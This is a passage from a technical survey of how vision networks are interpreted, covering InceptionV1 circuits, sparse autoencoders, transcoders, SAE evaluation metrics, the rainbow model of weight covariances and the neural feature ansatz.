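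On ImageNet, the certified circuits contained 34% of the units, compared with 70% for ordinary circuits. The units that certification dropped often responded to things that merely appear alongside the class, such as wrists in photographs of digital watches.

These scores are hard to interpret as evidence of faithfulness. The test uses only images of the class for which the circuit was built, so a circuit that assigned every image to that class would score 100%. And a circuit that is right on 94% of the hard photographs, when the full network is right on 7%, can't describe what the network does with them. It may show that the network contains good evidence for the class, which other units normally outweigh. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show that the circuit explains the network's answers.

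### The change of priorities in December 2026

Automation has changed what researchers mean by a circuit. The curve circuit is a method of detecting curves that a person can describe, check against the weights and rebuild. Circuits found automatically are mostly lists of the parts that matter for a class, tested by checking that removing or keeping those parts has the expected effect. Such a list can be enough to defend a model against misleading text, even if nobody can explain how the parts work.

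Some of the largest research groups have also moved away from complete explanations. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully by splitting the networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had turned towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction. A team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a year earlier.

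Anthropic's decision mainly concerns language models. Lindsey's reasons are that these models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and that investigators need to find out why models misbehaved. Neither reason applies to an image classifier such as InceptionV1, which is also far smaller than these models.

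## Splitting a layer into more features than it has units

InceptionV1's car feature became hard to trace at the layer where the network spread it over units that mainly detect dogs. If superposition produced that mixture, the car feature still exists in the layer as a direction, and a suitable calculation could separate it from the dog features. The usual tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. SAEs became popular in research on language models, and researchers have since used them to find features in vision networks that nobody had found by studying single units, though it is much less certain that the networks use these features.

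### Three features in two units

Take a layer with two units and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If the features have strengths $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the layer's activity is $a = f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + f_3d_3$. (The units can take negative values here, as they can before rectification.) A later layer can read feature $i$ by taking the dot product of $a$ and $d_i$, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, and then rectifying the result:

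$$\hat f_i = \max(0,\; d_i \cdot a).$$

Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others.

| Features active at strength 1 | Activity of the two units | Readings of the three features |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| First | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, its reading is correctly 1, because rectification removes the −0.5 that it contributes to each of the others. When two are active, they interfere, and each reading drops to 0.5. When three are active, they cancel out completely, so the layer looks the same as when none are active.

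How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of images, independently of the others, only about 1% of the images with at least one feature have two or more and give a wrong reading. If each feature is present in 30% of images, that share rises to a third. The network can therefore represent a third feature with few errors when features are rare. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), frequent or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones can be packed together with less error.

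Real layers have many more units, so their features can overlap much less. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that the overlap between two random directions shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of units. In a layer of 1,000 units, the overlap is typically about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the example. Ten other active features would then change a reading by only about 0.1, because their contributions partly cancel.

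### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a trained network, nobody knows the directions in advance or even how many there are. An SAE estimates them from examples of the layer's activity, while the network under study stays fixed. Let $a$ be the list of numbers that the layer produces at one position in an image. The encoder turns it into a longer list of feature strengths,

$$f = \max\big(0,\; W(a - b) + c\big),$$

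and the decoder rebuilds the activity from the dictionary directions $d_k$:

$$\hat a = b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k.$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$, the directions, and the constants $b$ and $c$ to minimise

$$L = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. The directions usually have length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

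The three-feature example shows why the penalty is necessary. Its directions sum to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) both rebuild the first feature's activity exactly, but their penalties are $\lambda$ and $2.5\lambda$. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this as a competition, in which a feature's strength must improve the reconstruction enough to offset its penalty.

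The penalty also makes the strengths too low. If one feature is active at strength 1 and the SAE assigns it strength $f$, the loss is $(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. *Top-K* SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $K$ largest strengths.

SAEs rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that a network's activity is a weighted sum of fixed feature directions (*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, 2025). In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) list three further assumptions.

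1. The dictionary is *overcomplete*, with many more features than the layer has units.
2. The directions are nearly at right angles, so $|d_k \cdot d_l|$ stays below some small number for every pair.
3. Only a few features are active at a time.

An SAE can meet all three conditions without its features matching anything a person would recognise. Chiaburu and colleagues therefore call the conditions at most necessary, not sufficient.

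### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b don't cover every direction, and earlier researchers had measured the gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on that layer and the four before it, using data from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Gorton sampled positions with strong activity more often because most positions show background and produce very little activity. The mixed3b dictionary had eight features for every unit.

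Gorton then tested the curve features with the same kind of drawn curves that the earlier team had used. Some features closely matched the known units. Others filled several gaps by responding to directions that no unit covered. Gorton also checked photographs at ten levels of response, from weak to strong.

Some features seem to separate the meanings of polysemantic units. The SAE divided one second-layer unit that Olah and colleagues could not classify into detectors of brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and more complex stripes. It also split a boundary detector in mixed3b, which responds more strongly when one side is fur, into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one.

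Another unit in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different directions. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each direction and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more SAEs with a larger $\lambda$. The third feature's maximum response fell while those of the single-direction features rose, which supports the suspicion. The change also means that the features found in a layer depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents this work as an early report and doesn't count how many features in the dictionary are interpretable.

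### Features spread across branches

InceptionV1 divides these later layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes and then joins their outputs. Gorton had trained the mixed3b SAE on the 5×5 branch alone, expecting each feature to lie in the branch with the most suitable filter size. In an SAE trained on the whole layer, however, many features seemed to be spread across branches. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, while some had almost none there. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the curve results stand, but an SAE trained on one branch can miss features that span several.

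Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained Top-K SAEs on five whole layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, and argues that the branches specialise. In mixed4b and mixed4c, features in the 5×5 branch often respond to animals in a certain pose or on one side of the picture. In mixed4d, colour features lie largely in a branch with 1×1 filters. The animal-part features in mixed4d have 40% to 60% of their weight in the 5×5 branch, which is a large share for one of the smaller branches, but studying that branch alone would still miss about half of each feature.

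Bozoukov also traced a small circuit by ablating a feature and looking for the largest change in the next layer. Features for animals facing left and facing right lead to one for animal faces, which leads to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. The first step resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues traced by hand. This single example doesn't show how common such circuits are, but it suggests that researchers can trace connections between SAE features in layers where polysemantic units had made this difficult.

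### Transcoders in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, researchers train SAEs on the activity at each patch or at the *class token*, an extra position that gathers information from the patches for the final answer. Some adapt the encoder to images. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used a convolutional encoder on DINOv3, so a feature's strength at one position also depends on neighbouring positions, but all positions share the same dictionary.

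An SAE describes what a layer's activity contains but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder's features can replace an MLP block's computation, which is why Ding and colleagues chose transcoders over SAEs for tracing circuits. Correlations between SAE features depend on the sampled images, so they are weak evidence about how the model handles other images.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, rebuild each block's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

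$$\hat y_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} \sum_k f_{i,k}\; d_k^{\,i\to j}.$$

Here $f_{i,k}$ is the strength of feature $k$ in layer $i$, and $d_k^{\,i\to j}$ is the direction the feature adds to the output of layer $j$. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained such *cross-layer transcoders* on two CLIP models. For one model, on CIFAR-100 photographs, the reconstructions were best in the first and last of its twelve layers and worst around the eighth to tenth.

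They then replaced the real MLP outputs with the reconstructions and measured how often the model chose the correct class from 100 ImageNet classes. The original model scored 80.4%.

| MLP blocks replaced | Class token only | All positions |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last 5 | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Last 9 | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| All 12 | 80.9% | 68.9% |

Replacing only the class token's outputs is an easy test, because the original blocks still process the patches and attention carries the results to the class token. When the transcoder also processes the patches, small errors accumulate from layer to layer. Ordinary transcoders, which use one layer at a time, did slightly better than the cross-layer version with everything replaced (70.1%). The cross-layer version is attractive because it divides each output into contributions from particular layers.

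Most of a block's output for patches came from features of the same layer, but the last block's output for the class token drew on features from many earlier layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues checked these contributions by replacing only the last block. Removing the layer that contributed most reduced accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four layers that contributed most left it at 80.6%. The contributions matter to the reconstruction, but they may not match the route that information takes in the model. A real MLP block receives only its own layer's input, so anything from an earlier layer has to pass through that input.

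### Changing a feature and drawing the result

An SAE feature is as hard to name as a unit if two properties always appear together in its top images. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, deal with this by changing the feature and turning the altered activity back into a picture. For a patch with activity $a$, they compute

$$a' = a + (\gamma - 1)\, f_k\, d_k,$$

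where $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, $\gamma = 0$ removes feature $k$, and larger values strengthen it. They add only the change to the original activity, which keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the result. A separate decoder network, trained to draw images from patch activity, then produces the picture. For one bird feature, the top photographs could have indicated pale tail feathers, a certain tail pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white.

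To measure how much such pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results for DINOv3 on bird photographs and ImageNet were as follows.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
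| Images with high activation | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus altered pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Images with high and low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus altered pictures | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding altered pictures to both kinds of photograph helped in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model, but by at most 1.8 points. Photographs with low activation helped more than the altered pictures did and are much easier to obtain.

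The decoder can't draw a class-token feature directly, so Gu and colleagues use backpropagation to find the patch features that influence it most and change those together. The target feature moved in the intended direction 87.0% of the time for class-token features but only 64.4% for patch features. Some of the pictures may therefore show something other than the feature, a fault that Gu and colleagues attribute to the SAE and the decoder.

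### Metrics that disagree

Researchers often judge vision SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activity, how few features are active, or how little the feature directions overlap. Chiaburu and colleagues compared these metrics with a score based on whether an explanation predicts a feature's behaviour.

1. Divide each image into a 4×4 grid and have a model write a caption for every square.
2. Take five images that strongly activate a feature. Give a language model the captions and the feature's strength on each square, and ask for the common concept.
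3. Give the language model that concept and the captions from ten new images, five of them strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the strengths.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

They applied this to 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset. The reconstructions were good in every case, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variation in activity, but the average explanation score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The score also didn't agree with another measure of interpretability, the similarity among the images that activate a feature. Most pairs of metrics were at best moderately correlated. Sparser SAEs had directions that overlapped more, the opposite of what the theory assumes.

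The correlation between sparsity and overlap is weaker evidence than 27 cases would suggest, because it effectively compares only three SAE types. These had about 50%, 20% and 0.8% of their features active, with hardly any variation within each type. An SAE with half its features active at once is also not sparse in any useful sense.

The explanation score has problems too. Sixteen people took the same test as the language model, and their results correlated with the model's at 0.62. But this comparison covered only two features and 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. A low score could also come from poor captions. The study gives good reason not to rely on any single metric, but it doesn't establish that the features are uninterpretable.

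### Comparisons with random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions, with 20 features active at a time on average, and gave each SAE a dictionary of the correct size. When all features were equally common, a Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67% of the variation in activity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, the Top-K SAE recovered 43% and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

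To test real activity, they used language models and compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had to keep some of their random starting values. The best of these versions let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed at least 0.8. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and was about as good for editing the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

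A limit of 0.8 leaves considerable room for learning. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, so a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can reach a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. SAEs whose directions couldn't move at all did clearly worse, explaining 58% of the variation in one comparison where ordinary SAEs explained 85%. But fixed random directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test, so a moderately good score means little without a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

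### Dependence on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data from different random weights learn different features. If an SAE recovered the network's own features, it should learn the same dictionary each time. Korznikov and colleagues count this instability among the method's known faults. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites later work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who describe the features as unstable but the subspaces as reproducible. Two SAEs might therefore divide the same few dimensions into different directions.

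This matters for claims about individual features, such as the claim that a curve detector is missing. Gorton's extra SAEs did contain counterparts of the three features from the double-curve unit, which is mildly reassuring, but this is evidence from only one unit.

### Tests against annotated concepts

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compare features with labels that people have given to photographs, including 312 attributes of birds. For each attribute they look for the feature that best matches it, using the score

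$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{images with both}}{\text{images with the feature active} + \text{images with the attribute}}.$$

If a feature is active on 80 images, 100 images show striped bellies, and 60 images are in both groups, the score is (2 × 60)/(80 + 100), or 0.67. An SAE may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for the belly, so Klotz and colleagues also let up to three features jointly represent an attribute.

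A feature can match an attribute merely because both occur with something else. To test for this, they used an image editor to change one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, and left the rest of the picture alone. The features matched to the new attribute should switch on, and those matched to the old one should switch off. If $\Delta$ is the average change, counting active as 1 and inactive as 0, the score is

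$$\Delta_{\text{added}} - \Delta_{\text{removed}}.$$

Trained SAEs clearly outperformed untrained ones, which scored close to zero. This is the best evidence here that SAEs for vision models find something real, because the test requires the right response to a controlled change. However, the untrained SAEs were an easier baseline to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' partly trained ones. Three metrics from earlier work failed the same check on the bird photographs. Two barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones or from random activity, and the third gave an untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

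SAEs still matched the attributes much less well than linear probes trained on the labels, so the activity contains information that doesn't appear as individual features. Larger dictionaries didn't solve this. For Top-K SAEs on the bird photographs, the match improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Having more features also increases the chance of a coincidental match. Two other designs matched best with only 512 and 256 features, fewer than the number of values CLIP uses to represent an image. Bird photographs involve only a fraction of what CLIP represents, so these results aren't evidence against superposition, but they show that a larger dictionary isn't always better. Like Network Dissection, the test also doesn't count consistent features that nobody has labelled.

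### Concepts that are not single directions

Some critics reject the assumption that a concept corresponds to one direction. A curve's orientation, for example, varies continuously and returns to its starting value after a full turn. Two dimensions can represent it as a circle, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. An SAE can only cover that circle with separate features, and ten would be as valid as twenty. If the critics are right, Gorton's missing curve detectors would be a finer division of a continuous property, not hidden members of a fixed set. It would also be unsurprising if two SAEs placed their features at different points on the circle.

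Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies of such cases, including one by Bhalla and colleagues (2026) that recommends studying *concept manifolds*, the curved shapes that concepts form in a layer's activity. The interpretability company Goodfire is developing a method that looks for groups of dimensions. According to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's technology chief Dan Balsam, the "rabbit" feature in vision models spans a few dimensions, with ears in one place and the face in another. In a video of a walking wolf, the activity in the recovered dimensions moves with the animal. Balsam expects researchers to need several tools for different parts of a model.

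One reply is that several SAE features together can describe what a single feature can't. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out when this is possible. A feature with a rectified encoder is active on one side of a flat boundary. Let $C$ be the set of activity patterns that belong to a concept and $D$ the set of all others, and let $\mathrm{Conv}$ be the smallest region without dents or holes that contains a set. Leaving aside points exactly on a boundary, one feature can isolate the concept only if

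$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \mathrm{Conv}(D) = \varnothing,$$

while several features that must all be active at once need only

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap D = \varnothing.$$

Several boundaries together can enclose a concept surrounded by others. In a two-dimensional example, the $F_1$ score rose from 0.41 with one feature to 0.89 with seven. In DINOv3's activity for photographs of ten classes, five features raised the score for tench, a fish, from 0.45 to 0.77. But combined boundaries cannot isolate a concept that forms a ring around another, because any region without holes that contains the whole ring also contains the middle.

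Top-K SAEs are less restricted, since a feature is active only if it ranks among the strongest, and the other features in effect supply extra boundaries. Of the 15 image and text concepts that Zhang and colleagues tested, 12 got their best score from a single Top-K feature. But such a feature can't be understood from its own direction alone.

Other researchers doubt that units need splitting, or would rather train networks layer by layer with separate units for each class. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Cammarata, who helped trace the curve circuits, that units which seem polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern. Splitting such a unit with an SAE would break up a feature the network already had.

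## Explaining a layer by the training that produced it

Units, circuits and sparse features are all ways of describing what training has put into a layer. Some researchers doubt that any such description of a large network can be short enough to be useful. They would settle for an end-to-end explanation and leave the individual units unexplained.

### The argument from compactness

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a program of fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They contrast this short program with the trained network, whose millions of weights hold what it has learned about many types of object.

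They contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that plays it well could have a short explanation. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and a network that does so may have no explanation much shorter than its weights, even though the program that trained it is short. Recognising a thousand kinds of object is probably like Go, since no short rule separates a hundred breeds of dog. In the same year, Richards and colleagues proposed a similar approach for neuroscience, explaining brains by their objectives, learning rules and architectures.

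Explanations of this kind make predictions. The network that learned to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect from its input. Lecture notes by Theodosis, *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, sketch a proof of a more surprising prediction. Suppose that an image's label depends on whether the number of black pixels in some secret set is odd or even. A small network can compute this label exactly, but if the set has more than one pixel, no weighted sum of the pixels has any correlation with the label, so the gradient contains almost no information about which pixels matter. Training then needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so one can predict that it will fail without having to inspect any units.

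### What the training recipe leaves out

An end-to-end explanation isn't enough to predict what a particular trained network will do with a new image. If the same program trains two networks from different random starting weights, they have the same end-to-end explanation but will give different answers for some photographs. Running one of the networks on such a photograph shows its answer but doesn't explain why it gave that answer.

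The training recipe is also compact only if it leaves out the data. A million ImageNet photographs at AlexNet's input size contain about 150 billion numbers, 2,500 times the number of weights in the network. Describing the kind of photographs used may be enough, since another million of the same kind would probably have produced a similar network, but the explanation then covers only what such networks have in common.

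Lillicrap and Kording concede that people may eventually understand trained networks. Their argument is a conjecture, since failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists. The hand-built curve circuit is a small counterexample, because a few rules were enough to generate it.

A middle position is to describe a network by averages over groups of neurons. Nobody can describe a gas molecule by molecule, but temperature and pressure, which are averages over the molecules, predict much of its behaviour. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* describes how theories of learning follow similar averages in networks, such as the correlation between a layer's activity and some property of the task, and how the averages that matter depend on the architecture and the learning rule.

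### The rainbow model

In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to every layer of a trained network. They look for properties that stay the same across training runs, because different random starting weights lead to different final weights.

Their model treats the incoming weights of each unit as an independent random draw from a distribution that all units in the layer share. In the simplest version the distribution is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with mean zero, so a table called the *covariance* determines it completely. Its diagonal holds the average squared weight on each input, and its other entries describe how the weights on two inputs vary together. For a layer with two inputs it might be

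$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A typical weight on the first input is then about 3 in size, with a random sign, and a typical weight on the second is about 0.1. No single unit has a specific function, but the layer as a whole responds almost entirely to the first input. Before training, $C$ treats all inputs alike, so the change in $C$ is what the layer has learned.

Two layers with different draws from the same distribution have different units. To see what they share, compare how a layer of $n$ units responds to two images $x$ and $x'$:

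$$k(x, x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(x)\,a_i(x').$$

Each unit contributes one random term, and the average of many such terms approaches a fixed value. Guth and colleagues prove that the expected squared error shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. Two wide layers therefore have nearly the same table of similarities between images, which is what CKA compares. Layers with identical tables can differ only by a rotation.

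The next layer has to allow for that rotation. If a layer produces the activity $a$ in one network and $Qa$ in another, where $Q$ is a rotation, then a unit with weights $w$ in the first network corresponds to a unit with weights $Qw$ in the second, because

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qa) = w \cdot a.$$

The model assumes that the weights in one layer depend on those in earlier layers only through this rotation. With Gaussian draws, the weights of layer $j$ are

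$$W_j = G_j\,\hat C_j^{1/2}, \qquad \hat C_j = A_{j-1}^{\mathsf T}\, C_j\, A_{j-1}.$$

Here $G_j$ is a table of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and $A_{j-1}$ is the rotation that aligns the previous layer with a reference network. The square root of a covariance is the table that gives the covariance when multiplied by itself. In the example, this square root has 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal, so it stretches the first input and nearly removes the second.

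### Drawing a new network from the covariances

If the covariances hold everything that a network has learned, a new network whose weights are drawn at random with those covariances should work as well as the trained one. Guth and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 using a *scattering network* with seven hidden layers. In this type of network, the designers fix the spatial filters in advance, and training sets only how the channels combine.

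1. Train a network and estimate the covariance of the weights in each layer.
2. Draw new weights for the first layer at random from its covariance.
3. Run the training images through both networks, and find the rotation that best aligns the new layer's activity with the trained layer's.
4. Rotate the second layer's covariance to match, and draw that layer's weights.
5. Continue up to the last hidden layer, then either rotate the trained network's final classifier or train a new one.

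| Network or method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Trained scattering network | 92% |
| New network from the covariances, new classifier | 89% |
| New network from the covariances, rotated classifier | 85% |
| Most methods that train only a classifier on fixed convolutional features | below 83% |
| An infinitely wide convolutional network with untrained features | 90% |

These figures are for the widest network tested. Narrower networks lost more accuracy when Guth and colleagues redrew their weights.

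The covariances were also simpler than their size suggests. In a smaller scattering network with three hidden layers, the weights of one 128-unit layer needed only about 30 directions to preserve the network's accuracy. In the seven-layer network, the directions in which a layer's input varied most worked nearly as well as the best ones, particularly in early layers. Those directions depend only on the images and the layers below, not directly on the labels. The statistics of photographs could therefore largely explain an early layer, while deeper layers depend more on the task.

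Guth and colleagues also tracked the weights during training and found that training mostly stretched the whole population of units along a few directions, hardly changing the units' positions relative to one another. Undoing the stretch nearly recovers the initial random weights, so the differences between units in this network were largely left over from the random start.

The sampled network's 85% accuracy can't show that the covariances captured everything training added. The drop from 92% to 85% nearly doubles the number of errors. Untrained features also reached 90%, so good accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't require trained features.

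Guth and colleagues found the Gaussian version inadequate for scattering networks of the usual widths on ImageNet. They also compared ResNet-18 networks of different widths trained on ImageNet. After rotation, the activity in most layers was more alike in wider networks, but in the last few layers the difference remained about as large as the activity itself.

Some independent evidence supports the focus on covariances. *Separation of scales and a thermodynamic description of feature learning* (2023) reports that the layers of some fully trained convolutional networks influence one another only through second-order averages of their activity. But the rainbow model takes its covariances from an already trained network. Explaining a layer by its training would also require knowing why training produces those covariances.

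### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose an answer. They suggest that a layer gives weight to its inputs in proportion to their influence on the network's output. An *ansatz* is an educated guess at the form of a solution, and theirs is

$$W^{\mathsf T}W \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} g_p\,g_p^{\mathsf T}.$$

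The left side is the layer's weight matrix multiplied by its transpose, which is the rainbow model's estimate of the covariance, up to a constant. On the right, $g_p$ is a vector of how fast the output changes with each of the layer's inputs for training example $p$. The product $g_pg_p^{\mathsf T}$ is a matrix with an entry for every pair of inputs, and the average of these matrices is the *average gradient outer product*.

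Take a network with two inputs whose correct output is $4x_1$, so that only the first input matters. It has one hidden unit and no rectification. After training, the hidden unit computes $2x_1 + 0x_2$, and the output doubles it. The output changes by 4 for each unit of $x_1$ and not at all with $x_2$, so $g = (4, 0)$ for every example. The two sides of the ansatz are

$$W^{\mathsf T}W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_p g_pg_p^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

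which are proportional. The learning rule explains how the weights get there. Each update to a first-layer weight is proportional to its input times the error signal. If $x_2$ is independent of $x_1$ and averages zero, the updates to its weight cancel as long as that weight is near zero, while the weight on $x_1$ grows.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85. For four tasks on photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97. In a network trained to detect glasses, the diagonal of $W^{\mathsf T}W$, displayed as an image, showed glasses.

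Part of this correlation comes from the network's structure rather than from training. The influence of a layer's inputs passes through the layer's own weights, so the right side always equals $W^{\mathsf T}KW$, where $K$ is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to the layer's outputs. If $K$ were proportional to the identity matrix, the ansatz would hold for any weights, even untrained ones. This structure doesn't explain why the weights and $K$ are aligned after training. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, show that the correlation amounts to this alignment and trace it to the weight changes that gradient descent makes.

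Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the ansatz to identify the features that particular networks relied on. A network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy gave high weight to the eyes, much like the network Zhang and Zhu described. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22.

In another experiment, they followed the weights through training on photographs of aeroplanes and trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The network soon classified nearly all the training images correctly but only about 80% of new ones. With further training, the weights on the star's pixels grew and accuracy on new images rose to 99.38%. The history of the weights explains both what the layer detects and when the network began to depend on it.

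### Convolutional networks and learning without backpropagation

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) extend the ansatz to filters in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*. A filter is applied to one patch at a time, so they take gradients with respect to patches of the layer's input and average the outer products of these gradients. The filter covariances correlated highly with these averages in AlexNet, VGG and ResNets trained on ImageNet.

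If the ansatz describes how features arise, the same rule should produce them in a system that isn't a neural network. The researchers tested this with *kernel machines*, which classify a new example by its similarity to the training examples and usually compute that similarity with a fixed formula.

1. Fit the kernel machine to the training data.
2. Compute the average gradient outer product of its predictions.
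3. Use the result to reweight the inputs in the similarity formula.
4. Fit the machine again and repeat.

No error signal passes backwards through the layers. The convolutional version developed edge detectors and clearly outperformed convolutional kernel machines with fixed formulas. This suggests that edge detectors don't require end-to-end training, only some process that strengthens whatever influences the prediction. But many image models develop edge detectors, so it would be stronger evidence if the procedure also produced something like the dog-head circuit.

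### Where the ansatz fails

The ansatz relates two properties of the same trained network, so it can't by itself predict the weights from the data. There is a way around this for the first layer. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) points out that the average gradient outer product of a trained predictor resembles that of the true relation between inputs and labels, even when the predictor is trained on surprisingly few examples. One could therefore estimate what a first layer should emphasise by fitting another model to the same data. This is harder for deeper layers, because their inputs are features that the layers below have to learn first.

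$W^{\mathsf T}W$ is also not always proportional to the average gradient outer product. Suppose the two-input network has two outputs, $4x_1$ and $x_2$, and each of its two layers multiplies the first input by 2 and the second by 1. Then $W^{\mathsf T}W$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, while the average gradient outer product, summed over the outputs, has 16 and 1, so $W^{\mathsf T}W$ matches its square root. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) prove that networks of $L$ layers without rectification follow the power $1/L$ if they start with balanced weights. They also give examples of networks with nonlinear units that violate the ansatz however well they fit the training data.

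*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) replaces the guess with a derivation. It applies to training with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. When training has converged, the pull of the loss and the shrinkage cancel:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_p \delta_p h_p^{\mathsf T} + \lambda W = 0.$$

Here $h_p$ is the layer's input for example $p$, $\delta_p$ lists how fast the loss rises with each of the layer's sums, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Multiplying by $W^{\mathsf T}$ and rearranging gives

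$$W^{\mathsf T}W = -\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_p \big(W^{\mathsf T}\delta_p\big)\,h_p^{\mathsf T}.$$

The bracket is the rate at which the loss rises with each input to the layer. The formula multiplies the gradient of the loss by the input, whereas the ansatz multiplies the gradient of the output by itself. The formula holds for any weight matrix that the network uses only to multiply a layer's activity. It doesn't cover networks whose training stopped before the two forces balanced, and it still doesn't identify what the emphasised directions represent.

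### A regular rate of class separation

Another regularity concerns what all the layers achieve together. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how well each layer separates the classes, using

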